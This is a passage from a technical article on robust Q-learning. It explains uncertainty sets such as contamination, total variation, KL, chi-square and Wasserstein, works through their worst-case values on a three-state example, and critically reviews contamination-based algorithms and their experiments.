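# Robust Q-learning: from contamination sets to general uncertainty sets and policy-based methods

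## Q-learning, robust decision processes and uncertainty sets

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. It uses experience alone to estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to take the action with the highest estimate. Robust Q-learning follows the same procedure but estimates the long-run reward in the worst environment within a specified set around the one that supplied the experience.

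Researchers made this change because policies often run in conditions slightly different from those they were designed for. Engineers train a controller in simulation and then run it on real equipment. In *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiao and Li (2025) point out that an agent trained in an ideal environment might fail dramatically under small disruptions. Operations researchers had met the problem earlier, when they estimated the probabilities in their models from historical records. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to those probabilities, while the estimates are often far from accurate.

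### One sampled next state as a learning target

The underlying model is a Markov decision process with S states, A actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that this action leads to each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward today, and if each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

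The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted total from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. For the best policy, the two satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) = max over b of Q(s′,b)

The sum runs over all next states. Anyone who knows P can solve the equation by starting from arbitrary numbers and applying the right-hand side again and again. Q-learning does without P. Each time the learner takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′, it moves one entry of its table part of the way towards a target:

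Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r(s,a) + γ V(s′) ]

The step size α lies between 0 and 1, the bracket is the target, and every other entry stays as it was.

Suppose an action can lead to three next states with values 10, 4 and 0, which have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the kernel. The Bellman equation uses the mean, 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, while a single observation gives only 10, 4 or 0. But the outcomes occur with the same probabilities that weight the mean, so with small steps the errors average out over many visits. Jiao and Li call the sampled target an unbiased estimate of the Bellman update. The maximum over b adds no bias, because it is taken separately within each next state, before the averaging. Sampling works here because the kernel enters the equation only through a plain weighted sum, which is no longer the case once robustness is added.

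### A game against nature

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition kernel with a set of kernels, called the uncertainty set. The modeller usually builds this set around a nominal kernel, which generates the training samples, and a radius determines the set's size. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value under any kernel in the set, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes this value.

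The standard way to think about this is as a game in which an imaginary opponent, nature, observes the policy and picks the kernel that lowers its reward most. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early account of the work they published in 2005, analysed the game at about the same time. (Nilim and El Ghaoui write it in costs, so their nature maximises. In rewards, nature minimises.)

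Both analyses need some limit on how nature's choices hang together. Iyengar calls his condition rectangularity, and the version that most later work uses is (s,a)-rectangularity: at each state-action pair nature picks a next-state distribution from a set U(s,a), and the pick at one pair leaves its options at every other pair untouched. Without such a condition, harshness in one place might oblige nature to be mild somewhere else. Nature would then have to plan over the whole process, and the problem would not split into one small minimisation per pair. With the condition it does split, and the robust Bellman operator T turns one table of Q-values into another:

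(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × min over q in U(s,a) of Σ q(s′) V(s′)

This is the ordinary Bellman update, except that it replaces the expected next-state value with its smallest value under any distribution in U(s,a). The optimal robust Q-function is the fixed point of T, and choosing the action with the highest robust Q-value in each state gives an optimal deterministic policy.

Iyengar proved that the robust operator T is a contraction, which means that applying it brings any two tables closer together. Take two sets of next-state values that differ by at most d in every state. Under any one distribution, their expectations also differ by at most d. Let q be the worst distribution for the first set. The second set's worst-case expectation is no higher than its expectation under q, so it is at most d above the first set's worst case. Swapping the roles gives the same bound in the other direction.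 Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by the discount factor reduces it to at most γd. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table. At γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. The proof works for any shape of U(s,a), even a non-convex one, and the rate is the same as without robustness.

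Taken literally, rectangularity lets nature choose a different distribution each time the process returns to the same state-action pair, whereas in many applications the true kernel is fixed but unknown. Iyengar showed that for stationary policies, which treat a state the same way at every visit, the worst-case value is the same whether nature must commit to one kernel or may keep switching. Nilim and El Ghaoui obtained the matching result for the optimal value of the infinite-horizon discounted game, and found that it does not matter which player moves first.

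Iyengar adds that a stationary policy is not the optimal reply to a kernel that stays fixed, but using history does not improve the worst-case value. Consider the kernel that assigns to every state-action pair the distribution that is worst for the optimal robust values. The ordinary Bellman equation for this kernel has the same solution as the robust equation, so no policy, even one that uses history, can achieve a higher value under it than the robust optimum. Memory can help only when the actual kernel is less adverse than this one.

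Li, Wang and Si (2025) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that s-rectangularity, a more general condition, links nature's choices across the actions available in a state, so the best policy may have to randomise. In their example of a stock manager, an (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one, even though real demand cannot react to the order.

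### Five uncertainty sets and their dual forms

Most work on robust Q-learning uses one of five kinds of set for U(s,a). For a fixed state-action pair, P denotes the nominal next-state distribution, q a candidate distribution in U(s,a), v the next-state values, and E an expectation under P.

The contamination set contains every mixture (1 − R)P + Rh, where h is any distribution over next states. The next state follows the nominal kernel P with probability 1 − R and is drawn from h with probability R. In the worst case, h puts all its mass on the state with the lowest value. The worst-case expected next-state value is therefore (1 − R) E[v] + R min v, which can be computed without optimising over h.

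Total variation (TV) distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in q and those in P. A TV set of radius σ contains every distribution that can be made from P by moving a total probability of at most σ from some next states to others. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖P) is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the ratio q/P, and the chi-square divergence χ²(q‖P) is the average, under P, of (q/P − 1)². Both measure how far the ratio of new to old probabilities strays from 1, but they penalise large ratios differently. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum, over all ways of rearranging P into q, of each amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It makes sense only where states have distances between them, such as positions in a room.

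Computing the worst case directly over any of these last four sets means minimising over distributions from which nobody has samples, with one unknown per next state. Convex duality turns this minimum into a maximum over a single number, and the formula being maximised contains expectations under P only. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang et al., 2026) gives all four dual forms with consistent definitions. In the table, ρ is the radius of both the chi-square and the Wasserstein set, d(z,y) is the distance between states z and y, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

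| Set | Condition on q | Worst-case next-state value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | q = (1 − R)P + Rh for some h | (1 − R) E[v] + R min v |
| Total variation | TV(q,P) ≤ σ | max over τ of { E[min(v,τ)] − σ(τ − min v) } |
| Kullback-Leibler | KL(q‖P) ≤ δ | max over η ≥ 0 of { −η log E[exp(−v/η)] − ηδ } |
| Chi-square | χ²(q‖P) ≤ ρ | max over τ of { τ − √((1 + ρ) E[((τ − v)₊)²]) } |
| Wasserstein | W(q,P) ≤ ρ | max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[min over y of (v(y) + λ d(z,y))] − λρ } |

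The single number means something different in each row. In the TV form τ is a cap. Next states worth more than τ count as τ, and the worst distribution takes probability from these states. In the KL form η acts like a temperature. The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−v/η) and rescales, so a low η shifts it strongly towards low-value states and a high η barely changes it. At η = 0 the expression stands for the lowest value among states that P can reach. The worst chi-square distribution multiplies each nominal probability by (τ − v)₊ and rescales, so states worth more than τ get zero probability. The Wasserstein λ is a penalty per unit of distance. In the expectation z is the nominal next state, and the inner minimum replaces it with another state y when the drop in value exceeds the penalty for the move.

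Huang and colleagues also give finite intervals guaranteed to contain the best value of the number, so a one-dimensional search suffices. For KL sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the problem by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval, in time proportional to the number of states times a logarithm of the accuracy. They conclude that robustness adds practically no computation when the nominal kernel is known.

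It helps to check the conventions when comparing papers. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) gives the TV dual with σ/2 where the table has σ, although its definition of TV distance already includes the factor of 1/2. The σ/2 version would fit a set that bounds the full sum of absolute differences by σ.

### The worst case for the three next states

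Go back to the next-state values 10, 4 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Contamination with R = 0.2 scales every nominal probability down by a fifth and places the freed 0.2 on the worst state. The result is 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76. A TV set of the same radius is harsher because nature can take the whole 0.2 from the best state, which leaves probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an expectation of 5.2. The dual agrees: between τ = 4 and τ = 10 its objective is 1.2 + 0.4τ, and the maximum sits at τ = 10. (With σ/2 it would come to 6.2, which the direct calculation rules out.)

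For the chi-square set, the worst case equals the mean minus √ρ standard deviations when the radius ρ is small. The standard deviation here is 3.6, so ρ = 0.2 gives 7.2 − 0.447 × 3.6, or about 5.59. Huang and colleagues caution that such variance formulas need extra conditions. In this example, the formula fails beyond a radius of about 1.65 because it would require a negative probability for the best state. The positive part in the dual form prevents this.

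The KL set has no such closed formula. At δ = 0.1, the best η is about 8.6 and the worst-case value is about 5.52.

| Set and radius | Worst-case probabilities of 10, 4 and 0 | Worst-case value | Radius at which the value is 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination, 0.2 | 0.48, 0.24, 0.28 | 5.76 | 0.28 |
| Total variation, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.20 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square, 0.2 | 0.39, 0.42, 0.19 | 5.59 | 0.31 |
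| Kullback-Leibler, 0.1 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | 5.52 | 0.14 |

The same radius gives different amounts of protection under different uncertainty sets. At a radius of 0.2, the KL value would drop to about 4.81, below all the others, whereas at 0.1 it lies between the TV and chi-square values. The radii in the last column match only for these next-state values, because the chi-square reduction depends on the variance of those values (while the shortcut holds) and the contamination reduction depends on the gap between their mean and their minimum. Comparing two robust algorithms at "the same radius" under different sets is therefore not very informative by itself.

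The Wasserstein value depends on the distances between states, which the example has not yet specified. The radius limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. If all three states are one unit apart, a radius of 0.2 allows 0.2 of probability to move between any two states, which gives the TV answer of 5.2. If the states instead lie on a line, with the middling one a unit from both the best and the worst, moving probability from best to worst uses twice as much of the radius. The worst case then moves 0.2 of probability from the state with value 10 to the state with value 4, and the resulting value rises to 6.0.

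The sets also differ in whether the worst-case distribution can put probability on next states that the nominal kernel never reaches. KL and chi-square sets rule this out because both divergences are infinite for such a q, as Huang and colleagues note. TV, Wasserstein and contamination sets allow it, the last because h is arbitrary. If the nominal probabilities were changed to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the state worth 0 would never occur in training, and no KL or chi-square radius could bring the worst case below 4. The TV value would be 5.6 at radius 0.2, with a fifth of the probability on the unseen state, and 0 at radius 1. Similarly, if a driving simulator never produces a skid after a certain manoeuvre, a larger KL radius will not prepare the policy for one.

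Nilim and El Ghaoui consider both sets that bound KL(q‖P) and sets that bound KL(P‖q). Only the latter let q place probability on states outside the nominal support. In most later papers on robust Q-learning, a KL set is one that bounds KL(q‖P).

The radius can be chosen as a margin for statistical error. Iyengar does this with a classical approximation: if the distribution at a state-action pair is estimated from n observations, then n times the KL divergence between the truth and the estimate is distributed approximately as half a chi-square random variable with S − 1 degrees of freedom. With three possible next states and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 30 observations, and more data would justify a smaller set. Huang and colleagues instead treat the radius as a parameter of the problem, without claiming that the set covers estimation error. The radius then expresses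 how much the deployment environment might differ from the training one, and more training data does not shrink it. Most theoretical work on robust Q-learning takes this second approach, fixing the radius and studying how many samples suffice to find the corresponding robust values.

### Where the samples come from and what the learner stores

Robust Q-learning methods differ in how the learner obtains data. A simulator, or generative model, returns an independent next state from the nominal kernel for any state and action the learner requests. Papers often call this the synchronous setting, because the learner can update every entry of the Q-table in each round. In the single-trajectory, or asynchronous, setting, the data come from one continuous run of a fixed behaviour policy, and the learner cannot choose which state comes next.

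Guarantees for a single trajectory depend on two further quantities. Jiao and Li define the minimum occupancy μ_min as the long-run share of time that the trajectory spends at its least visited state-action pair, and the mixing time as the number of steps after which the starting point largely stops mattering (formally, after which the distribution of the current pair is within TV distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, from any start). With 1,000 state-action pairs, μ_min is at most 1/1,000, so the trajectory visits the rarest pair at most once every 1,000 steps on average, whereas a simulator can generate a sample from that pair at any time.

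Both sources produce samples from the nominal kernel, not the worst-case one. In the three-state example, the observed next-state values still average 7.2, while the robust update under a total variation radius of 0.2 requires 5.2. For most uncertainty sets, a single sample no longer gives an unbiased target.

Model-based methods first estimate the whole nominal kernel, then solve the robust Bellman equation with the estimate. They must store a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or S²A numbers. A model-free method stores the Q-values and at most a few further numbers per state-action pair, so its memory grows as SA. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, that is one billion probabilities compared with 100,000 Q-values. The gap would be smaller for a sparse kernel, which has few possible next states per pair. Wang and colleagues observe that model-based methods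 generally need fewer samples, but that their storage requirements make them impractical for large problems.

How much memory a learner needs depends partly on how it accesses data. A learner can draw a large batch of next states at one state-action pair, use it to compute a robust target, discard it and move to the next pair. Several model-free algorithms for KL sets work this way, which keeps memory at order SA. Jiao and Li object that this design requires a simulator, because on a single trajectory the samples for a given pair are scattered among those for other pairs, and a learner must carry information from one visit to the next to combine them.

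## Contamination sets: robust Q-learning from one sample at a time

Ordinary Q-learning can use each observed transition once and then discard it, because a single next state gives an unbiased target. Two early robust Q-learning algorithms kept this one-sample update. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, used it with balls and ellipsoids around the nominal kernel, but their guarantee fails for many discount factors close to 1. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, removed that restriction by switching to the contamination set.

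### A region detached from the unknown kernel

Roy and colleagues start from a set whose members have the form P + x. Here P is the nominal next-state distribution at a state-action pair, and x is a perturbation from a region U that the modeller specifies in advance. The entries of x sum to zero, so adding x only moves probability from some states to others. For such a set, the worst-case next-state value is

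E[V] + min over x in U of Σ x(s′)V(s′)

The sampled value V(s′) is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, as in ordinary Q-learning. The minimum depends only on U and the current table, so the learner can compute it without knowing P. The robust target is the ordinary target r + γV(s′) plus γ times this minimum, which is zero or negative.

P + x must be a probability distribution, with every entry between 0 and 1, so the permitted perturbations depend on P after all. Roy and colleagues drop these limits and minimise over a larger proxy region of the same shape. Some members of this larger set therefore give negative probabilities to some states.

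The damage depends on β, the largest distance (the sum of absolute differences) from any point of the proxy region to the nearest permitted perturbation. The absolute values of the entries in a proxy "distribution" can add up to as much as 1 + β, so one update can multiply an existing error by up to γ(1 + β), whereas a true robust update multiplies it by at most γ. If γ(1 + β) < 1, and the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, the algorithm converges with probability 1. Its limit differs from the true robust Q-function by at most γβ/(1 − γ(1 + β)) times the largest robust Q-value. At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 10% of the largest robust Q-value for β = 0.01 and 82% for β = 0.05, and the guarantee no longer applies once β reaches 1/9 (about 0.111).

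The condition allows only small values of β. Suppose an action leads to one next state for certain, and the proxy region allows up to u of probability to shift between that state and one other, in either direction. Shifting probability away from the certain state gives a valid distribution. The opposite shift would give the other state probability −u, but the proxy region includes it, so β = 2u. The condition then requires u to be below about 0.026 at γ = 0.95, and below about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Roy and colleagues point out that β is zero, and the limit exact, when every nominal distribution lies far enough from the boundary of the set of distributions. With a ball or an ellipsoid, a single impossible transition rules this out.

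Wang and Zou call the condition on the discount factor stringent, which seems fair. They also object that the relaxed set no longer has the nominal kernel at its centre. This objection is harder to reconcile with the definitions in the 2017 paper, where every member of that set is still P plus a perturbation. The relaxation instead removes the guarantee that the members are distributions.

A further limitation is that the update can lead to a different policy from ordinary Q-learning only if the region differs between state-action pairs. If the region is the same everywhere, the minimum over x is a single number, and the update subtracts the same amount from every target. This lowers every Q-value by the same total, so the ranking of the actions in each state doesn't change. Roy and colleagues stress that ordinary Q-values can lie very far from the robust ones, but with a common region the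 gap is the same for every state-action pair.

### One observed state as the centre of the set

Wang and Zou borrow the contamination set from robust detection, a branch of statistics in which Peter Huber used it in 1965 to test one hypothesis against another. The mixture (1 − R)P + Rh is a probability distribution for any distribution h, so there are no limits to drop. The modeller chooses R, and the learner does not know P.

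Their idea is to build the set around a crude estimate of P. When the learner takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′, it estimates P by the distribution that puts probability 1 on s′. This is a poor estimate of P on any one occasion, but on average it equals P. The contamination set around it contains the mixtures that land on s′ with probability 1 − R and follow h otherwise. Nature's best choice of h is to go to the state with the lowest value in the whole table, so the worst-case value over the estimated set is (1 − R)V(s′) + R min V. (The paper works with costs, and its formula has a maximum in place of the minimum.)

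The algorithm runs on a single trajectory. At each step the learner

1. chooses an action with a fixed behaviour policy and observes the reward r and next state s′;
2. computes V in each state as the highest Q-value there, and finds the minimum of V over all states;
3. updates the entry for the current pair and leaves every other entry alone:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR min V ]

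Setting R = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm stores only the Q-table, which has S × A entries. It needs a list of all the states, because it takes the minimum over all of them, including those the trajectory has not yet reached, which still have their initial values.

The target is unbiased because the worst-case next-state value is linear in P. Averaging the bracket over next states drawn from P gives

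r + γ(1 − R) Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γR min V

which is exactly the robust Bellman operator for the contamination set. The term with min V passes through the average unchanged, since it does not depend on which next state occurred. In the running example, with next-state values 10, 4 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and R = 0.2, the three possible observations give worst-case values of 8, 3.2 and 0. Their average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 5.76, the correct answer.

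The same recipe fails for total variation. A TV ball of radius 0.2 around a single observed state consists of the distributions that keep at least 0.8 on that state, which is the contamination set around it. The one-sample estimates are therefore still 8, 3.2 and 0, and their average is still 5.76, but the true TV value is 5.20. A learner who applied the recipe to a TV set would converge to the contamination answer and overestimate the worst-case value. This happens because the TV value is a convex, nonlinear function of P, so averaging the worst-case values for single observations does not give the worst-case value for P.

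### Convergence and sample complexity

Since the target is unbiased and the robust operator is a contraction, standard stochastic approximation theory applies. Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability 1 when the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. As in ordinary Q-learning, the trajectory must also visit every state-action pair infinitely often. The result holds for any discount factor below 1.

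Their finite-time result was the new element, because the 2017 analysis had established only convergence in the limit. It assumes that the behaviour policy produces a uniformly ergodic chain, meaning that the trajectory approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate from any starting point. With a suitably small constant step size, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps that suffices for an error of order ε in every entry is

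1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

where μ_min is the minimum occupancy and t_mix the mixing time. The expression containing ε usually dominates. Take 1,000 state-action pairs that the trajectory visits equally often, a discount factor of 0.9, a mixing time of 100 steps and a target error of 0.1. The accuracy term comes to 10¹⁰ steps, before constants and logarithms, and the mixing term to 10⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the accuracy term by 32.

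This bound matches, up to a constant factor, the one Gen Li and colleagues proved in 2020 for ordinary Q-learning on a single trajectory. Wang and Zou conclude that their algorithm converges as fast as its non-robust counterpart. But both bounds are upper bounds, so the two algorithms may still need different numbers of samples on a given problem.

The proof shows why robustness adds so little. It splits the error after t steps into the remaining initial error, the accumulated sampling noise, and the errors carried over from earlier tables at each update. Sampling noise comes from the difference between the sampled and the true next-state probabilities. The contamination term adds none, because min V multiplies every probability equally and both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the difference cancels. The remaining noise comes from V(s′), which is scaled down by 1 − R. For a given table,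 the variance of the robust target is therefore (1 − R)² times that of the ordinary target. The rest of the proof follows the ordinary analysis almost line by line.

The same paper has a companion algorithm, robust TDC, for evaluating a fixed policy with linear function approximation.

### Contamination compared with total variation

Wang and Zou correctly remark that the contamination set of radius R lies inside the TV ball of the same radius, since the TV distance between (1 − R)P + Rh and P is R times the distance between h and P, and so at most R. But they wrongly infer that the TV set is "less conservative" than theirs. It is more conservative, as in the running example, because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher.

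The error matters because a value guaranteed over the contamination set of radius R may not hold over the TV ball of the same radius. Every member of the contamination set keeps at least a fraction 1 − R of each nominal probability. In a TV ball, nature can remove an outcome altogether if its nominal probability is no larger than the radius. In the example, a TV radius of 0.2 allows nature to cut the probability of the worst state from 0.1 to zero (though it would gain nothing by doing so), and no contamination set with R below 1 contains the resulting distribution.

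The remark also mentions Pinsker's inequality, by which the TV distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL ball of radius 0.1 lies inside a TV ball of radius 0.224. The KL ball need not lie inside the contamination set of radius 0.224, because that set excludes some distributions in the TV ball. In the running example, the worst distribution in the KL ball gives the best state a probability of 0.39, while every distribution in the contamination set gives it at least 0.47.

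### An ordinary policy with a shorter horizon

The term γR min V made the analysis easy because it is the same for every state and action. For the same reason it has no influence on which action is best. Write g = γ(1 − R). The robust Bellman equation for the contamination set is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + g Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γR min V

Subtracting the constant c = γR min V/(1 − g) from every Q-value, and so from every V-value, removes the last term and leaves the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal kernel with discount factor g. The robust Q-function is therefore an ordinary Q-function plus a constant, and the optimal robust policy is the optimal nominal policy for the discount factor γ(1 − R).

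With γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, g is 0.855. The effective horizon, usually measured as 1/(1 − γ), falls from 20 steps to about 7 when g replaces γ. Training an ordinary Q-learner with a lower discount factor in effect produces a contamination-robust policy.

Nature's interference has this effect because, in the worst case, the process jumps to the lowest-value state with probability R at every step. No action makes the jump less likely or changes where it leads, so the agent can't take precautions against it. The agent can only give less weight to plans that a jump might cut short. At R = 0.1, only about a fifth of fifteen-step plans finish without a jump.

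The resulting policy is not necessarily cautious in the everyday sense. Suppose an action gives an immediate reward of 1 but leads to a guaranteed loss of 10 fifteen steps later, and the alternative has neither but is otherwise identical. The nominal policy avoids the action because the later loss, at a discount factor of 0.95, is equivalent to an immediate loss of 4.63. The robust policy takes it because a discount factor of 0.855 reduces that figure to 0.954, which is less than the immediate reward.

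TV sets behave differently because nature takes probability from the best outcomes of each action, and how much this lowers the action's value depends on how spread out its outcomes are. For example, the uncertain action in the running example has a mean of 7.2, while another action leads for certain to a state worth 6.8. Both actions give the same immediate reward, and the lowest value of any state is 0. Contamination at 0.2 reduces the means to 5.76 and 5.44, so the uncertain action is still better. Under TV at 0.2 they become 5.20 and 5.44, which makes the certain action better.

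In an appendix to *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) state as a proposition that robust decision processes with contamination sets are ordinary ones with a reduced discount factor. They use this to argue that the contamination set is "very limited" compared with the general sets they study. They direct this argument at the contamination-based method in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where Wang and Zou (2022) recommend the set for systems that suffer random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers in sampling. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) makes the related observation that the contamination penalty does not depend on the policy, so the optimal policy is deterministic.

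*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) obtains the smaller discount factor by using a fail state, from which the agent collects nothing further. The lowest value is then zero, so the common term vanishes and the robust operator for a fixed policy is the ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. The paper studies constrained learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a second accumulated quantity within a threshold. It warns that the smaller discount factor is for finding the policy, and that the thresholds and the tests in shifted environments should keep the original one.

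The equivalence requires that nature be free to send the process to any state and that R be the same everywhere. If nature can send the process only to states near the current one, as in an adjacent contamination set, the minimum varies from state to state and is no longer a common term. If R is larger for some actions than for others, the robust policy learns to avoid the actions with larger R, because they carry a greater chance of ending up in the worst state. A modeller who knows which actions are fragile can therefore make the policy cautious about them by giving them a larger R.

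The last condition is that the learner can find the best policy in every state at once, as it can with a full table. For any fixed policy, the same algebra gives

robust value in s = V_g(s) + (γR/(1 − γ)) × min V_g

where V_g is the policy's ordinary value at discount g. The optimal policy for g has the highest V_g in every state, so it also has the highest minimum, and both parts of the sum agree. In a restricted class of policies, such as those that a small neural network can represent, one policy may be better from the starting state and another better in the worst state. The robust objective then has to trade them off, with a weight of 1.9 on the worst state at γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, and the shorter discount alone no longer settles the choice.

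In the tabular case, the learner can also obtain the robust values by running ordinary Q-learning at discount g and then adding (γR/(1 − γ)) min V_g to every entry. With γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, this addition can magnify an error up to 2.9 times. Even allowing for this, the accuracy term in the ordinary Q-learning bound, evaluated at g = 0.855, is about 24 times smaller than the one in Wang and Zou's theorem. Their analysis uses the factor γ throughout, although only the part of the error common to all entries shrinks that slowly, while differences between entries shrink at the faster rate g.

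### Experiments on FrozenLake, CartPole and Taxi

Wang and Zou tested the algorithm on three small problems from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test environments. In FrozenLake the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it, in CartPole it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Taxi it collects and delivers a passenger. They trained each policy in a disturbed version of the environment, where the next state was uniformly random over all states with probability p and followed the true kernel otherwise. They then tested the policies in the true environment and plotted the accumulated discounted reward with the 5th and 95th percentiles of 30 runs.

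| Problem | Discount factor | Step size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| CartPole | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Taxi | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random. Wang and Zou report that robust Q-learning earned much more reward overall than ordinary Q-learning, and that its advantage grew as p and R increased. They take this to demonstrate robustness to model uncertainty.

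The theorem does not cover these tests, however, because the test environment lies outside the uncertainty set. The set is centred on the disturbed kernel, which gives every FrozenLake square a probability of at least p/16, and every kernel in the set keeps at least a fraction 1 − R of that probability. With p = 0.1 and R = 0.2, each square has a probability of at least 0.005. In the true game, the agent can reach at most three squares in one move and the others have probability zero, so no R below 1 brings the true kernel into the set. The same is true of CartPole and Taxi, where most states cannot be reached in a single move.

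The mismatch arises because contamination is not symmetric. The disturbed kernel belongs to the contamination set of radius p around the true kernel, but no contamination set around the disturbed kernel contains the true one. TV distance is symmetric, so a TV ball of radius p around the training kernel would have included the test environment.

The reported gain is therefore an empirical finding, and the shorter-discount argument makes it a slightly puzzling one. The random jumps in training are also the same for every state and action. By the algebra used above, ordinary Q-learning in the disturbed environment should converge to the policy that is optimal in the true environment at discount γ(1 − p). Robust Q-learning should converge to the one for γ(1 − p)(1 − R). For FrozenLake with p = R = 0.1, the two discount factors are 0.864 and 0.778. If the tests discount rewards at 0.96, as the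 training does, the ordinary learner's target is the closer of the two, and there is no general reason to expect the robust policy to score higher. (The ends of episodes complicate the picture. A finished episode has a fixed value of zero and does not receive the common term, so the jumps act as a small bonus for keeping the episode going.)

One possible explanation is that the Q-tables never came close to their limits. For an error of order 1 at γ = 0.96, the theorem requires a step size below 3 × 10⁻⁶ times an unspecified constant. The FrozenLake runs used 0.8, so each entry consisted mostly of its latest target. With such a large step size, the random jumps make the estimates fluctuate, and the robust update should fluctuate less because it puts less weight on V(s′). The obvious control would be ordinary Q-learning with discount factor γ(1 − R). Wang and Zou compare only with ordinary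 Q-learning with discount factor γ, so their results cannot separate the effect of the robust formulation from that of a shorter horizon.

They also compared robust Q-learning on Taxi with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2017. RARL trains a second player to disturb the agent. In this version, the adversary picks a state, and the process moves there with probability R and otherwise follows the unperturbed kernel. Training alternates between improving the agent with Q-learning against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against the fixed agent. In the test, after each action, the process jumped with probability p to the state with the lowest estimated value. Robust Q-learning achieved a higher reward than RARL, and its results varied less during training.

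This test suits the contamination model much better, since jumps to the worst state with probability at most R are exactly what the set allows around the unperturbed kernel. The result is also expected, because RARL has to learn by trial where the adversary should send the agent, and must revise the answer each time the agent changes. Robust Q-learning finds this state directly from its own table by taking the minimum of V. This shortcut is not available outside contamination sets, so we cannot conclude much about adversarial training in general from the comparison.

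### Starting from a predicted table

A recent variant of contamination Q-learning keeps the same update but starts from a predicted Q-table. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the optimal robust Q-function from a description of the task in ordinary language. They train it on Q-tables computed offline for other tasks.

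They bound the initial error using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to derive a guarantee about its next one. They hold out some tasks from training and record the largest prediction error on each. With 99 such tasks and a permitted failure rate of 10%, they would use the 90th smallest error as the bound. If the new task is exchangeable with the old ones (roughly, if it comes from the same source), its initial error is below this bound with a probability of at least 90%.

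They then insert the number q into the convergence bound for contamination Q-learning with a constant step size. One part of the bound starts at q/(1 − γ) and shrinks by a fixed factor over each block of steps, where a block is long enough for the trajectory to visit every state-action pair. The number of blocks required therefore grows with the logarithm of q. At γ = 0.95, halving the initial error saves at least 13 blocks. The rest of the bound comes from sampling noise and the chosen tolerance, and does not depend on the initial table.

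Banerjee and Tsukamoto acknowledge that the noise part can dominate this bound and make it too conservative to be very useful in practice. They therefore apply conformal prediction a second time, to whole training runs, to bound the distance to the optimal table at all iterations simultaneously. The learner can use this second bound to decide when to stop. In their experiments on mazes of different sizes, with several contamination levels, the predicted tables reduced the initial error and sped up convergence, and the conformal bounds followed the true error more closely than earlier guarantees did.

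The method needs similar tasks that someone has already solved, both to train the predictor and to calibrate the first guarantee. It converges to the same table as before, so the policy is still the nominal optimum at discount γ(1 − R). With a full table and one R for all pairs, an ordinary Q-learner with that discount factor could use the same kind of warm start.

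## Kullback-Leibler sets with a simulator: multilevel Monte Carlo

The one-sample update that works for contamination sets overestimates the worst-case value for a total variation set (5.76 instead of 5.20 in the running example). For Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets, it gives no robustness.

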